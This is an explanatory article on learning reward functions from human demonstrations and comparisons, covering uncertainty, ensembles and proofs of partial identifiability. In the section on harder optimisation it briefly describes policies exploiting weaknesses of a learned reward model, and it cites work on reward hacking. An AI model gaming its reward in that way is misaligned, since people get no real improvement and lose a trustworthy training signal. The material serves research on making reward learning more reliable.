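# Uncertainty about learned reward functions, and why a single estimated reward transfers poorly to new environments

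## Learned rewards, single estimates and distributions over rewards

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, improves its behaviour by trial and error. A reward function gives a number to each state, action or outcome, and training pushes the agent towards behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. A programmer can write the reward function for chess in one line, but it is much harder to write one for driving well, tidying a room or answering a question helpfully. Since about 2000, researchers have therefore worked on learning reward functions from what people do, which of two results they prefer, and the rough rules they write down.

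Evidence of this kind usually fits many reward functions. Most methods keep only the best fit and train an agent on it as if it were correct. *RewardUQ* (2026), an ETH Zurich comparison of methods, says that single estimates are still the norm for language models. An estimate that worked in the environment where people gave the evidence can fail in others. The alternative is to keep the other candidates too, as a probability distribution or as a set of models that can disagree.

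### A robot, a rug and a cup of tea

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) illustrates reward learning with a robot near a rug. The definitions here use a variant of that example with made-up numbers. A household robot has to carry a cup of tea from the kitchen to the table. A state is everything relevant about the situation at one moment, in this case where the robot stands and whether it holds the cup. An action is a move in one of four directions. The dynamics are the probabilities of each next state, given the present state and the action. On a wet floor, for example, the action "forward" might move the robot forward nine times in ten. A policy is a rule that determines which action the robot takes in each state.

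Later rewards usually count for less. A reward t steps from now is multiplied by γ^t, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1, and the return is the sum of these discounted rewards. A Markov decision process consists of the states, actions, dynamics, reward and discount factor.

Suppose the owner's true reward is 10 for delivering the tea and −1 for every square of rug the robot drives over. The straight route takes three steps, the first two on the rug. The detour takes five steps on bare floor. If the wheels never slip and γ is 0.9, the straight route returns −1 − 0.9 + 8.1 = 6.2, and the detour returns 10 × 0.9⁴, or about 6.56. The detour is the best policy. A robot that drives straight has a regret of 0.36, the true reward it loses by not following it.

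### Where the evidence comes from

The oldest source is demonstration. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set out the problem of recovering a reward function from observed optimal behaviour. People are rarely optimal, though, and the field soon moved to a model in which better options are exponentially more likely. In this Boltzmann model, if R is the return of an option,

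P(person chooses option i) = exp(β·Rᵢ) / sum over all options j of exp(β·Rⱼ).

The coefficient β represents how rational the person is. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows, the probability of choosing the best option approaches 1. When the owner carries the tea, the two routes differ by 0.36, so the model predicts that the owner will walk round 59 per cent of the time at β = 1 and 86 per cent at β = 5. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) applies the formula to each action in turn instead of to whole routes, because nobody can pick a complete route in advance when the dynamics are random.

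Comparisons ask less of people. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of video clips, one or two seconds long, of a simulated robot or a game, and asked which they preferred. To turn the answers into a reward they used the Bradley-Terry model, which is the Boltzmann model with two options:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))).

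If clip A scores 3 and clip B scores 1, the model predicts that people will choose A about 88 per cent of the time. Scores of 103 and 101 give the same prediction, since only the difference matters. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that a person answers at random 10 per cent of the time, which lowers this prediction to 84 per cent and caps all predictions at 95 per cent. Developers of language models use the same formula, with a prompt as the state and the model's answer as the action. A neural network fitted to such comparisons is called a reward model.

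*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats a hand-written reward as evidence about the true reward rather than as a definition of the task. In its example, an engineer named Alice expects her robot to meet only grass and dirt paths, and writes a reward that sends it quickly to a target and keeps it off the grass. The robot later meets lava. Alice's reward has no sensible value for lava, and a robot that takes the reward literally may drive straight in. The paper assumes that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour in the environment they had in mind, so the probability of the written reward rises exponentially, at a rate set by β, with the true return of the behaviour it produces there. No training environment contained lava, so a true reward with a heavy penalty on lava explains what Alice wrote as well as one with no penalty, and the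 robot treats both as possible. In one of the paper's approximations, the robot works out how it would behave in the training environment under the written reward, then learns from that behaviour as if an expert had demonstrated it β times.

Jeon and colleagues observed that demonstrations, comparisons and written rewards can all be modelled as a person choosing from a set of options, some of them unstated, where each option corresponds to robot behaviour with some reward. The probabilities from the three sources can then be multiplied together, provided each source depends only on the true reward and the model of the person is right.

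### What a single estimate keeps

The usual way to choose a single reward is maximum likelihood, which selects the reward function under which the observed choices were most probable. Choi and Kim (2011) showed in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that most earlier algorithms for learning from demonstrations amount to a closely related method, which selects the most probable reward given the demonstrations and a prior. Convenience is a major reason for using a single estimate. Jeon and colleagues note that computing the full distribution over rewards is often intractable, and that much of the work with neural networks estimates only the maximum.

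Suppose that 8 of 10 people prefer clip A to clip B. The best-fitting difference in reward is the logarithm of 8/2, about 1.39. If 800 of 1,000 people prefer A, the best-fitting difference is the same, but its standard error falls from about 0.8 to 0.08. A single estimate records the ranking and the size of the difference, but not how much evidence supports it or which other rewards would have fitted as well or nearly as well.

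### Posteriors and ensembles

A posterior keeps them. It comes from Bayes' rule applied to reward functions:

P(reward | data) is proportional to P(data | reward) × P(reward).

The last factor, the prior, represents what one assumed before seeing the data. In 2007, Ramachandran and Amir's *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* used Bayes' rule to infer a probability distribution over reward functions from an expert's actions.

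In the tea example, the robot knows that delivery is worth 10 but not how much the owner minds about the rug, so it starts with three equally likely penalties per square. It then watches the owner walk round the rug once and assumes β = 1.

| Penalty per square | Probability of walking round | Posterior | Best route at γ = 0.9 | Best route at γ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.18 | 0.10 | straight | straight |
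| −1 | 0.59 | 0.33 | round | straight |
| −5 | 1.00 | 0.57 | round | round |

The maximum likelihood estimate is −5, and it would have been −50 if that had been a candidate, because a larger penalty always makes the walk round more probable. The true value in this example is −1. The error does no harm in the owner's house at the old discount factor, since the robot goes round under either penalty.

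The posterior's accuracy depends on the model of how the person makes choices. Ghosal and colleagues proved that a higher assumed β concentrates the distribution on fewer rewards, and that if the person made a poor choice, the likelihood of the true reward falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. In the example, raising β from 1 to 5 cuts the posterior probability of "does not mind the rug" from 10 per cent to about 0.02 per cent, based on a single walk when the person may have been absent-minded. Earlier work often fixed β at 1 or another default. When the right value is unknown, Ghosal and colleagues advise erring on the low side.

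Exact posteriors can't be computed for large neural networks, so the common substitute is an ensemble of several reward models trained separately on the same task. Their mean serves as the estimate and their standard deviation as the uncertainty. If three models score one clip 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1, and another clip −1, 2 and 5, both clips have a mean of 2, but the standard deviations are 0.1 and 3. Christiano and colleagues had already used such an ensemble, fitting each member to its own random resample of the comparisons. They averaged the members into a single reward for training and used the disagreement only to decide which clips to ask about next. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) describes a recent version with ten members. Language-model developers have versions that need less computation, most of which share one large network among the members.

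Raw scores can overstate how much ensemble members disagree. Comparisons determine only differences in reward, so one member can score every clip 100 points higher than another and still agree with it on every preference. Christiano and colleagues therefore normalised each member before averaging, and the 2026 ensemble measures the variance of the predicted preference instead of the raw score. Models can also agree on a wrong answer because they share an architecture and training data, and this error is harder to catch.

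### Noise and ignorance

There are two kinds of uncertainty about the clip that 80 per cent of people prefer. We can't be sure what the next person will say, however many people have already answered. We also can't be sure that the share is really 80 per cent, but that uncertainty shrinks as more people answer. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, use the standard terms: the first kind is aleatoric, which comes from chance, and the second is epistemic, which comes from lack of knowledge. Their example of aleatoric uncertainty is whether a coin will land heads or tails. Their example of epistemic uncertainty is whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail, which a dictionary would settle.

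For a learned reward, the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends partly on how the reward is modelled. *RewardUQ* assumes a fixed reward and treats only the answers as random, so any uncertainty about the reward itself is epistemic. Other researchers let the reward vary. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) treats the spread between several people's scores for the same action as aleatoric uncertainty and disagreement within an ensemble as epistemic uncertainty. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) gives each human teacher a separate level of rationality, which can be negative for someone who tends to choose the worse answer.

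The definitions of these terms are less settled than the coin example suggests. *Position* (2025), a critique of how researchers apply the terms to language-model agents, considers a case in which only two models remain possible and they completely contradict each other. Epistemic uncertainty is then at its maximum if it means disagreement between the models, but close to zero if it means the number of models still possible.

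*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves that some uncertainty that is not due to chance remains however much data the system collects of the kind it meets in use, but disappears after a single observation of another kind. The rug penalty is an example if the owner never errs. Penalties of −1 and −5 both predict that the owner will walk round the rug every time, so a thousand more deliveries would not help tell them apart. Asking whether the owner would still go round if it took nine steps would separate them, because the owner would cross the rug if the penalty were −1 but not if it were −5. More data helps only if the remaining candidates make different predictions about it.

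### Why people expected rewards to transfer

An engineer who wants good behaviour in a new house could learn a reward instead of copying the old policy. Abbeel and Ng (2004) gave the classic reason for doing so in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They wrote that all of reinforcement learning presupposes that the reward function is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". Their example was motorway driving, where repeating an expert's exact path is useless because the traffic is different every time, while the expert's priorities stay the same.

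Arora and Doshi (2018) point out in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a small change in the dynamics, such as noisier wheels, can ruin a policy but leaves the reward unchanged, so the agent can use it to plan again. If new states appear, the reward only needs to be extended to cover them. In one successful use of a learned reward, researchers learned a helicopter pilot's preferences over 24 features from recorded flights and used the resulting reward to teach a remote-controlled helicopter advanced manoeuvres.

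The argument holds for the true reward, but a learned reward is only one that fits the data. Abbeel and Ng acknowledged this gap. Their algorithm is guaranteed to produce a policy that performs nearly as well as the expert's under the expert's unknown reward. It does this by matching how often the expert meets each feature of the environment, and they stated that it need not recover the reward itself. Researchers still hope to learn rewards that transfer. Gui (2025), in *Inversely Learning Transferable Rewards via Abstracted States*, looks for them by learning from two or more differing versions of a task, so that the data may rule out rewards that fit only one version.

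### Four ways of reusing a reward

**New dynamics or a new discount factor.** Suppose the robot keeps its best estimate, −5, when the true value is −1. If an engineer lowers γ to 0.7, the best route is straight across, with a true return of 3.2, but the robot still goes round for 2.4, a regret of 0.8. If γ stays at 0.9 and a new sofa lengthens the way round to nine steps, the regret is 1.9. The opposite mistake can be worse, since a robot that assumes −1 when the true value is −5 has a regret of 6.0 after γ is lowered to 0.7.

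Alice's lava is an example of a state never seen in training. *Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) gives another example, a robot that has learned to bake a cake in one kitchen. If the robot will only ever work there, any reward that produces the right behaviour is good enough. But a different kitchen may offer options that the first one lacked, and rewards that led to the same behaviour in the first kitchen can then lead to different behaviour.

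The method of Christiano and colleagues trains the reward model and the policy together. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) describes a loop in which the current policy, initially random, produces clips that people compare, the reward model learns from their answers, the policy improves, and the cycle repeats. People thus see and correct the errors that this particular policy runs into, and Christiano and colleagues found that this continuing feedback kept the agent from exploiting weaknesses in the reward. In a relearning test, researchers freeze the finished reward model, train a new policy on it from scratch and score that policy by the true reward. The new policy may reach states that the earlier policy rarely visited, and people no longer correct the reward model's errors there.

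**Harder optimisation in the same environment.** The environment stays the same, but the agent searches more thoroughly for high scores. For example, a language model answers the same sort of prompts under the same reward model, but training pushes it further from the answers that people compared. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explain that the policy may then exploit weaknesses of the reward model without any real improvement. The standard precaution is to subtract from the reward a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from the model it started as. This limits drift, but the penalty doesn't depend on how much evidence supports a high score.

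## Proofs about what demonstrations and comparisons leave undetermined

As with the rug penalty, if two rewards predict exactly the same demonstrations, or the same answers to every question, no amount of such evidence can distinguish them. The true reward is then only partially identifiable. Researchers have worked out which rewards cannot be told apart under most common kinds of evidence.

### Rewards that fit any demonstration

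A reward function that gives the same reward c at every step, whatever the agent does, fits any demonstration. If the task never ends, every policy has a return of c + γc + γ²c + … = c/(1 − γ), so every policy is optimal. The owner who carries tea round the rug behaves optimally under this reward, and so does a robot that spins on the spot.

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell called this problem degeneracy. They characterised the full set of rewards under which an observed policy is optimal, then suggested picking the one that most separates that policy from worse ones. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, describes this as choosing by maximum margin. The rule excludes constant rewards, which give no margin, but a large margin isn't evidence that a reward is true. In the tea example, walking round the rug beats the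 straight route by 0.36 if the penalty is −1 per square and by about 8 if it is −5, so the rule picks −5 although the true value is −1.

### Potential shaping

Constant rewards are easy to spot. It is harder to spot a reward that looks nothing like the true one and still leads to the same behaviour. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) contains a recipe for making such rewards. Give each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and change the reward for moving from s to s′ by action a to

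R′(s,a,s′) = R(s,a,s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Along a path through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the added terms, discounted as usual, are

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels with the −γΦ(s₁) from the second. The γ²Φ(s₂) terms cancel in the same way, and so on, so after n steps only γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀) remains. Since γ is below 1, the first term approaches 0 as n grows. The return of every endless path from s₀ therefore falls by exactly Φ(s₀), whatever the agent does, so the best policy doesn't change.

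Suppose a world has two states, A and B. At each step, the agent can stay or move to the other state. Staying in B gives a reward of 1, and every other action gives 0. Let γ = 0.9, Φ(A) = 0 and Φ(B) = 20.

| Step | True reward | Added term | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in A | 0 | 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 |
| Move from A to B | 0 | 0.9 × 20 − 0 = 18 | 18 |
| Stay in B | 1 | 0.9 × 20 − 20 = −2 | −1 |
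| Move from B to A | 0 | 0.9 × 0 − 20 = −20 | −20 |

The shaped column looks like the preferences of someone who loves arriving in B but dislikes being there. Yet the best policy under both rewards is to go to B and stay. Starting from A, the true reward gives 0 for the move and 1 for each step after, for a discounted total of 0.9 × 10 = 9. The shaped reward gives 18 for the move and −1 for each step after, for a discounted total of 18 − 9 = 9. The totals agree because Φ(A) is 0. Moving back and forth between A and B to collect the 18 repeatedly gains nothing, because each 18 is followed one step later by a loss of 20, which discounts to 18.

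Engineers often add extra rewards during training to guide an agent. Ng, Harada and Russell traced some well-known bugs in this practice to added rewards that aren't potential differences, and showed that well-chosen potentials can cut learning time substantially. They also proved that, without further knowledge of the environment, adding a potential difference and multiplying the reward by a positive number are the only changes guaranteed to preserve the agent's optimal behaviour. This makes it harder to learn a reward from behaviour, because an observer can't tell from what the agent does which potential was added.

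Economists who infer preferences from sequences of choices met the same limit. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) traces the result to econometrics work from 2002 and stresses that the limit comes from the model, not from any particular estimation method. The theorem concerns an expert with Boltzmann noise. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) explains that such an expert's behaviour depends only on the differences in value between the actions available in a state, so raising all of those values by the same amount leaves the behaviour unchanged. In the two-state world, a reward for each state and action consists of four numbers. The expert's behaviour provides only two, the probability of staying in A and the probability of staying in B, which leaves Φ(A) and Φ(B) undetermined.

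Statisticians can make the answer unique by adding a normalisation, such as fixing the reward of one action in every state, but the resulting reward is correct only if that convention is. Bayesian inference can't separate tied rewards either. Bayes' rule multiplies their probabilities by the same likelihood, so the ratio between them stays at its prior value however many demonstrations are added. Agreement within an ensemble is also no evidence about the potential, since all the members may have learned the same shaped reward.

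### Sorting rewards by the data they predict

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) puts these separate results in a common form. It treats a source of data as a function f that takes a reward and returns the data a person with that reward would produce. If the true reward is R*, the learner receives f(R*), and even with unlimited data it can end up at any reward R′ for which f(R′) = f(R*). The function therefore sorts all possible rewards into groups that produce the same data, and the data can only identify which group contains R*.

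An application also sorts rewards into groups. Let g be the function that takes a reward and returns what the engineer needs from it, such as a best policy in a certain house. Two rewards are interchangeable for the engineer if g gives the same result for both. The data are good enough, and any remaining ambiguity is harmless, when any two rewards the data can't distinguish are interchangeable, that is, when f(R₁) = f(R₂) always implies g(R₁) = g(R₂).

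By the same test, one source of data is at least as informative as another if each of its groups fits inside one of the other's groups. Any ambiguity in a quantity also carries over to whatever is calculated from it, so many ambiguities don't need a separate proof.

The table gives the main results of Skalse and colleagues. These results hold when data is unlimited, the environment and discount factor are known, and people behave exactly as the model describes. A fragment is a stretch of behaviour that can start anywhere, while a whole trajectory begins in one of the task's starting states and runs to the end.

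| Data | What stays open |
|---|---|
| Optimal policy, showing every best action in every state | Any change that keeps the same actions best |
| Paths followed by an optimal policy | The same, plus almost anything in states the policy never visits |
| Boltzmann policy with known β | Potential shaping; successor-state redistribution |
| Paths followed by a Boltzmann policy | The same, plus rewards for unreachable transitions |
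| Noisy (Boltzmann) comparisons of fragments | Only rewards for impossible transitions |
| Noisy (Boltzmann) comparisons of whole trajectories | Shaping with one potential shared by all starting states; unreachable transitions |
| Noiseless comparisons of fragments | Impossible transitions and the scale of the reward; in some environments also other changes that preserve the order of rewards and keep zero at zero |
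| Noiseless comparisons of whole trajectories | At least the scale, unreachable transitions, and the shaping that noisy comparisons miss; the full list is unknown |

Comparisons of fragments are so informative because potentials don't cancel in a clip that starts in one state and ends in another. In the two-state world, a person might compare a one-step clip of moving from A to B with one of staying in A. Under the true reward, both clips are worth 0, so the Boltzmann model predicts an even split. Under the shaped reward, the first clip is worth 18, and almost everyone should choose it. A few answers are therefore enough to tell the two rewards apart, which no number of demonstrations could do.

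### Luck, and places nobody goes

Successor-state redistribution arises when an action can have more than one result. Suppose that on the wet floor "forward" moves the robot forward nine times in ten and leaves it skidding on the spot once in ten. The owner doesn't care which happens, so the true reward is 0 for both results. A reward of 1 for moving forward and −9 for skidding also averages 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 9 = 0. A person who plans by average reward will choose "forward" equally often under both rewards, so demonstrations can't be used to tell whether the owner is indifferent to skids or hates them but finds them exactly offset by smooth progress.

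Skalse and colleagues proved that this ambiguity is already present in the expected return of each action, and therefore in everything calculated from those returns, including all the standard models of demonstrators. Comparisons avoid it, because a person can watch one clip that ends in a skid and another that doesn't and say which is better. The ambiguity also disappears if the engineer assumes that the reward depends only on the state and the action, as in much earlier work, because such a reward can't represent a dislike of skids as such.

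Rewards for transitions that never occur are undetermined for a simpler reason. If an action can't lead from the kitchen to the attic in one step, no demonstration or clip will show that transition, and its reward can take any value. The same is true of unreachable transitions, which no path from the task's starting states leads to, such as those into lava for Alice's robot during training.

Optimal demonstrators leave more of the reward undetermined than noisy ones do. A Boltzmann demonstrator takes every action some of the time, so it eventually visits every reachable state. An owner who always takes the best route around the rug never enters the spare room, so the reward there can be almost anything. Skalse and colleagues point out that it can't be too high, because then the owner would have gone in.

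Skalse and colleagues proved that two sources of evidence are more informative together than either is alone if each can distinguish some reward functions that the other cannot. In a single environment, though, most sources leave much the same ambiguity about the reward. With unlimited noisy comparisons of whole trajectories, for example, demonstrations from a Boltzmann demonstrator add no information.

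### Why mistakes carry information

Oddly, people who err can reveal more about their rewards than people who never do. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives an example. An agent can take a safe action worth 0 or a gamble that wins half the time and otherwise loses 10. If a win is worth 11, the gamble is worth 0.5 on average and is the best choice. If a win is worth 9, the gamble is worth −0.5 on average and the safe action is better.

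When comparing the three possible outcomes, a person who never errs always prefers the win to the safe result and the safe result to the loss. Their answers are the same whether a win is worth 11 or 9, so the agent can't use them to decide what to do. In the Boltzmann model, the share of people who choose the win over the safe result depends on how much better it is. If β is 0.1, about 75 per cent choose a win worth 11 and about 71 per cent choose a win worth 9. One or two thousand answers would usually be enough to distinguish the two values.

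Information about the size of a difference in reward is easily lost. At β = 1, people would pick the safe result over the win about once in 60,000 answers if the win were worth 11, and about once in 8,000 if it were worth 9. No project collects that many answers to one question. The result also depends on the exact form of the noise, as Skalse and colleagues warn. If someone presses the wrong button one time in ten however large the difference is, their mistakes reveal nothing about its size. The advantage of noisy comparisons in the table therefore assumes Boltzmann noise and unlimited data, and a modest sample from real people may not show it.

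Asking about the gamble itself gets the same information more directly. Skalse and colleagues also analysed choices between lotteries, meaning probability distributions over whole trajectories. These choices determine the reward up to its scale, one shared starting potential and the rewards of unreachable transitions, even if the person never errs. In the example, asking once whether the person would take the gamble or play safe distinguishes 11 from 9.

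### The constant that comparisons miss

The result for fragments allows comparisons between clips of any length, even between a single step and no step at all. But researchers usually show people two clips of equal length, and Knox and colleagues proved that the answers then lack important information about the reward.

Comparisons between clips of equal length don't determine whether a constant c has been added to the reward for every step. In a task without discounting, every 50-step clip gains 50c, so the difference between any two clips stays the same, and so does the predicted answer to every comparison. If all episodes have the same length, the constant does no harm, because every policy gains the same amount. But if an agent has to reach a goal that ends the episode, and the true reward is −1 per step, then shorter routes are better. Adding 2 makes the reward +1 per step, which fits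 the comparisons equally well, but the best policy is now to avoid the goal for as long as possible.

Adding a constant to every reward was harmless in the endless tasks considered earlier because, with discounting, it is potential shaping with the same potential in every state. Once episodes can end, the state after the end must have a potential of 0, so the states can't all share the nonzero potential that a constant requires.

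Knox and colleagues ran into this problem in small grid worlds with episodes of varying length. Agents trained on rewards from the usual model performed extremely badly until the researchers added a stopgap fix, whether the answers were simulated or real. A common precaution is to make every episode equally long, as Christiano and colleagues did. Knox and colleagues suspect that the missing constant is part of the reason for this practice.

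They proposed a different model of how people answer, based on a clip's regret instead of its total reward. Regret measures how much return each action gives up compared with the best action available at that moment. They illustrate this with two clips of a car. In the first, the car speeds towards a brick wall but hasn't hit it yet, and in the second, it escapes a crash with a scrape. The first clip contains more reward, since the scrape reduces the reward in the second and the coming crash happens after the first clip ends. Most people would presumably prefer the second clip, and the regret model predicts this.

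Knox and colleagues proved that if people answer by regret, unlimited comparisons of equal-length clips always identify a reward with the same best policies as the true one. This holds with or without noise, and even when episodes vary in length. The regret model also predicted people's preferences in a grid-world delivery task better than the usual model did, and led to better-aligned policies. The proof assumes that people can recognise the best action when they see it, which is doubtful in tasks they couldn't do themselves. It also guarantees the best policies only for the environment in question, so the reward itself may still be wrong. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) extends this kind of analysis to tasks with several objectives, first describing which rewards predict the same answers and then examining what can still be guaranteed.

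### Goals or mistakes

All these results assume that we know how the person turns goals into behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, dropped that assumption. They describe a person as a reward function and a planner, a rule that takes a reward function and produces a policy. The planner contains all the person's skill, biases and blunders. An observer who knows the person's policy perfectly still has to work out which reward function and planner produced it.

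Their first theorem says that any reward is compatible with any policy. The proof takes one line, since one can always imagine a planner that produces the observed policy whatever the reward. Three other explanations of the owner who walks round the rug show how bad this is:

- The owner wants nothing, and walks round by blind routine.
- The owner gets a reward of 1 for doing exactly what they do at each moment, and grabs it without looking ahead.
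- The owner gets a reward of −1 for doing exactly that, and always picks the worst action.

The exact opposite of the sensible explanation also fits the owner's behavior. An owner who hates tea, loves crossing the rug and reliably acts against their own wishes behaves just like one who wants tea and a clean rug. A robot that used this explanation to help the owner would keep the tea away and drive over the rug.

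A robot that can't choose among the candidate rewards also can't find a policy with low regret under all of them. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem by Everitt and colleagues to show that for any policy the robot might follow, some reward gives it at least half the largest possible regret. To see why, take the reward R for which the gap between the best and worst policies is largest. The robot's regret under R is the gap between its policy and the best one, and its regret under −R is the gap between its policy and the worst one. These two regrets add up to the whole gap, which is the largest possible regret, so at least one must be half of it or more.

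A preference for simple explanations does not reliably rule out the perverse ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the planner and the reward. A program that outputs the true pair needs only a few more lines to apply the planner to the reward and obtain the policy, and a few more to build any of the three explanations listed above from that policy. None of the three can therefore be much more complex than the true pair. Flipping the sign of both the planner and the reward also takes only a few lines, so the exact opposite of the true pair is about as simple as the true pair itself.

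This part is a proof, given a reasonable programming language. One could design a language that gives the true pair a very short name, but nobody knows how to do that without knowing the pair. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the true explanation is considerably more complex than the three bad ones. Their reasons are empirical. People's judgements about what is irrational vary between cultures and with the order of questions, and a full account of a bias such as anchoring would have to explain why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. If they are right, a learner that favours simplicity will rank a bad explanation above the true one.

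Watching the person in more environments can narrow down the potential of a shaped reward, but it need not rule out a perverse planner, because the planner can be perverse in every environment. It does help to assume something about people that doesn't come from their behaviour, for example that they usually do what gets them what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. They note that people read each other's wishes all the time and often agree, so people must share some of these assumptions.

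Beliefs can also explain the same behaviour. The owner may not mind wheel marks, and may walk round the rug because they think it is wet. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) extends partial identifiability from an agent's reward to its whole model of the world, and examines which actions the agent might take in a new situation, given what its past behaviour leaves undetermined.

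### Wrong models of the person

Practical methods avoid Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem by fixing the planner in advance, usually as the Boltzmann model, but a bad choice can't be detected from the data. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that any policy that gives every action a nonzero probability is the Boltzmann policy of some reward. In a single environment, the Boltzmann model therefore perfectly fits anyone with such a policy, however irrational they are, and their mistakes become part of the inferred reward.

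Skalse and Abate then asked how wrong the model can be before the learned reward is wrong too. They call a learned reward good enough if it has the same best policies as the true one or, by a stricter standard, ranks all policies in the same order. They proved that two rewards rank all policies in the same order exactly when they differ only by potential shaping, successor-state redistribution and a change of scale.

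A learner that assumes perfect optimality has no margin for error by either standard. One that assumes the Boltzmann model finds the best policies if the person takes every action at least occasionally and the best actions most often. If a habit makes the owner cross the rug six times in ten when going round would be better, the learner concludes that crossing is better. If the owner instead makes a random wrong move one time in ten, however serious the consequences, the learner still finds the best move in every situation, even though a Boltzmann person doesn't err this way. But it wrongly concludes that a short detour and a dropped cup are equally bad, because the owner makes both mistakes equally often. It gets the full ranking right only if its model has no errors except in β.

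None of the standard models tolerates a wrong discount factor or wrong dynamics. This surprised Skalse and Abate, since engineers often pick the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily. But the proof requires the best policies to be exactly right, and they expect a nearly correct discount factor to produce nearly correct policies.

Experiments suggest that these errors matter in practice. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) reviews simulations by Chan and colleagues in which a wrong model of the person led to large errors in the learned reward, and a more accurate model led to smaller ones. Freedman and colleagues found that being wrong about which options the person was choosing among can be catastrophic. Shah and colleagues tried learning the planner from data instead, but ran into considerable practical difficulties.

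### People who change their minds

The standard models multiply a reward t steps away by γᵗ, which is a well-documented error. Hyperbolic discounting, which multiplies the reward by 1/(1 + kt) for some positive k, better fits experiments with people and animals. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) illustrates the difference with the example of a gym. Buying a membership is worth −1, exercising −16, and enjoying the benefits afterwards 30. Going home is worth 0 and ends the episode.

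With k = 1, the full plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the start, so the person chooses it. After the purchase, the rest of the plan is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so the person now prefers to go home, even though they foresaw everything that has happened. Only exponential discounting avoids such reversals in every case.

The same reward can produce three kinds of behaviour, depending on how the person handles this change of heart. A resolute person sticks to the original plan and exercises. A naïve person buys the membership but goes home. A sophisticated person foresees the change of heart and never buys. A learner that assumes the person is optimal and discounts exponentially could explain the naïve buyer only by inferring that owning a membership is at least as good as not buying one, when it actually costs 1.

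Some ambiguity about the reward remains even when the learner is given the correct discount function and the correct type of person. Skalse and Abate proved that naïve and sophisticated behaviour, with Boltzmann noise added, is the same for rewards that differ by a version of potential shaping adapted to each type. In nearly any environment whose episodes have a bounded length, another reward produces the same behaviour but has different best policies under exponential discounting with factor γ. The exception is when the person's discount over the first step equals γ, which in the gym example means γ = 0.5. An assistant that learned from such a person and then planned with exponential discounting could therefore choose the wrong policy, even with unlimited data and a perfect model of the person.

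### When the ambiguity is harmless

An agent can behave well without learning the true reward. In the two-state world, the shaped reward sends the agent to B just as the true one does. Skalse and colleagues proved a similar result for a large class of cases. If four conditions hold, optimal or Boltzmann demonstrations, noisy comparisons of fragments, and noisy comparisons of whole trajectories are each sufficient for finding a best policy.

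The environment has to stay the same, including its dynamics and discount factor. The model of the person has to be right, at least in the respects that affect which policy is best. There has to be enough data to remove all ambiguity except what is in the table, which in theory means an unlimited amount. Training has to find a policy that is best under the learned reward.

Reinforcement learning often stops at a policy that is good but not optimal, so engineers rarely meet the last condition, and the reward's ranking of suboptimal policies matters. A Boltzmann demonstrator's behaviour determines the ranking of all policies, because shaping and redistribution don't change it. An optimal demonstrator's behaviour doesn't determine the full ranking. For example, if the owner always walks round the rug, and never across it or through the garden, the garden route could be nearly as good or disastrous.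 This matters because a half-trained robot might settle on the garden route.

The theorem that optimal demonstrations can be sufficient assumes that the demonstrator shows every optimal action, not just one of them. Under a constant reward, every action is optimal, so such a demonstrator would do everything, including spinning on the spot. An owner who only ever walks round the rug therefore rules out a constant reward. But if the owner might be picking one of several equally good options, a constant reward could still be the true one. Skalse and Abate proved that among models of optimal behaviour, only the one in which people show all their best actions guarantees the right optimal policies.

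Noiseless comparisons are the main exception to the engineer's reply. They can fail even in the environment where people gave them, as the gamble worth either 0.5 or −0.5 shows. In a deterministic environment, the order of whole trajectories is enough, because the agent only has to find the highest-ranked one. When outcomes are random, the agent has to weigh good outcomes against bad ones, so it also needs to know how much better one is than another, which the order doesn't show.

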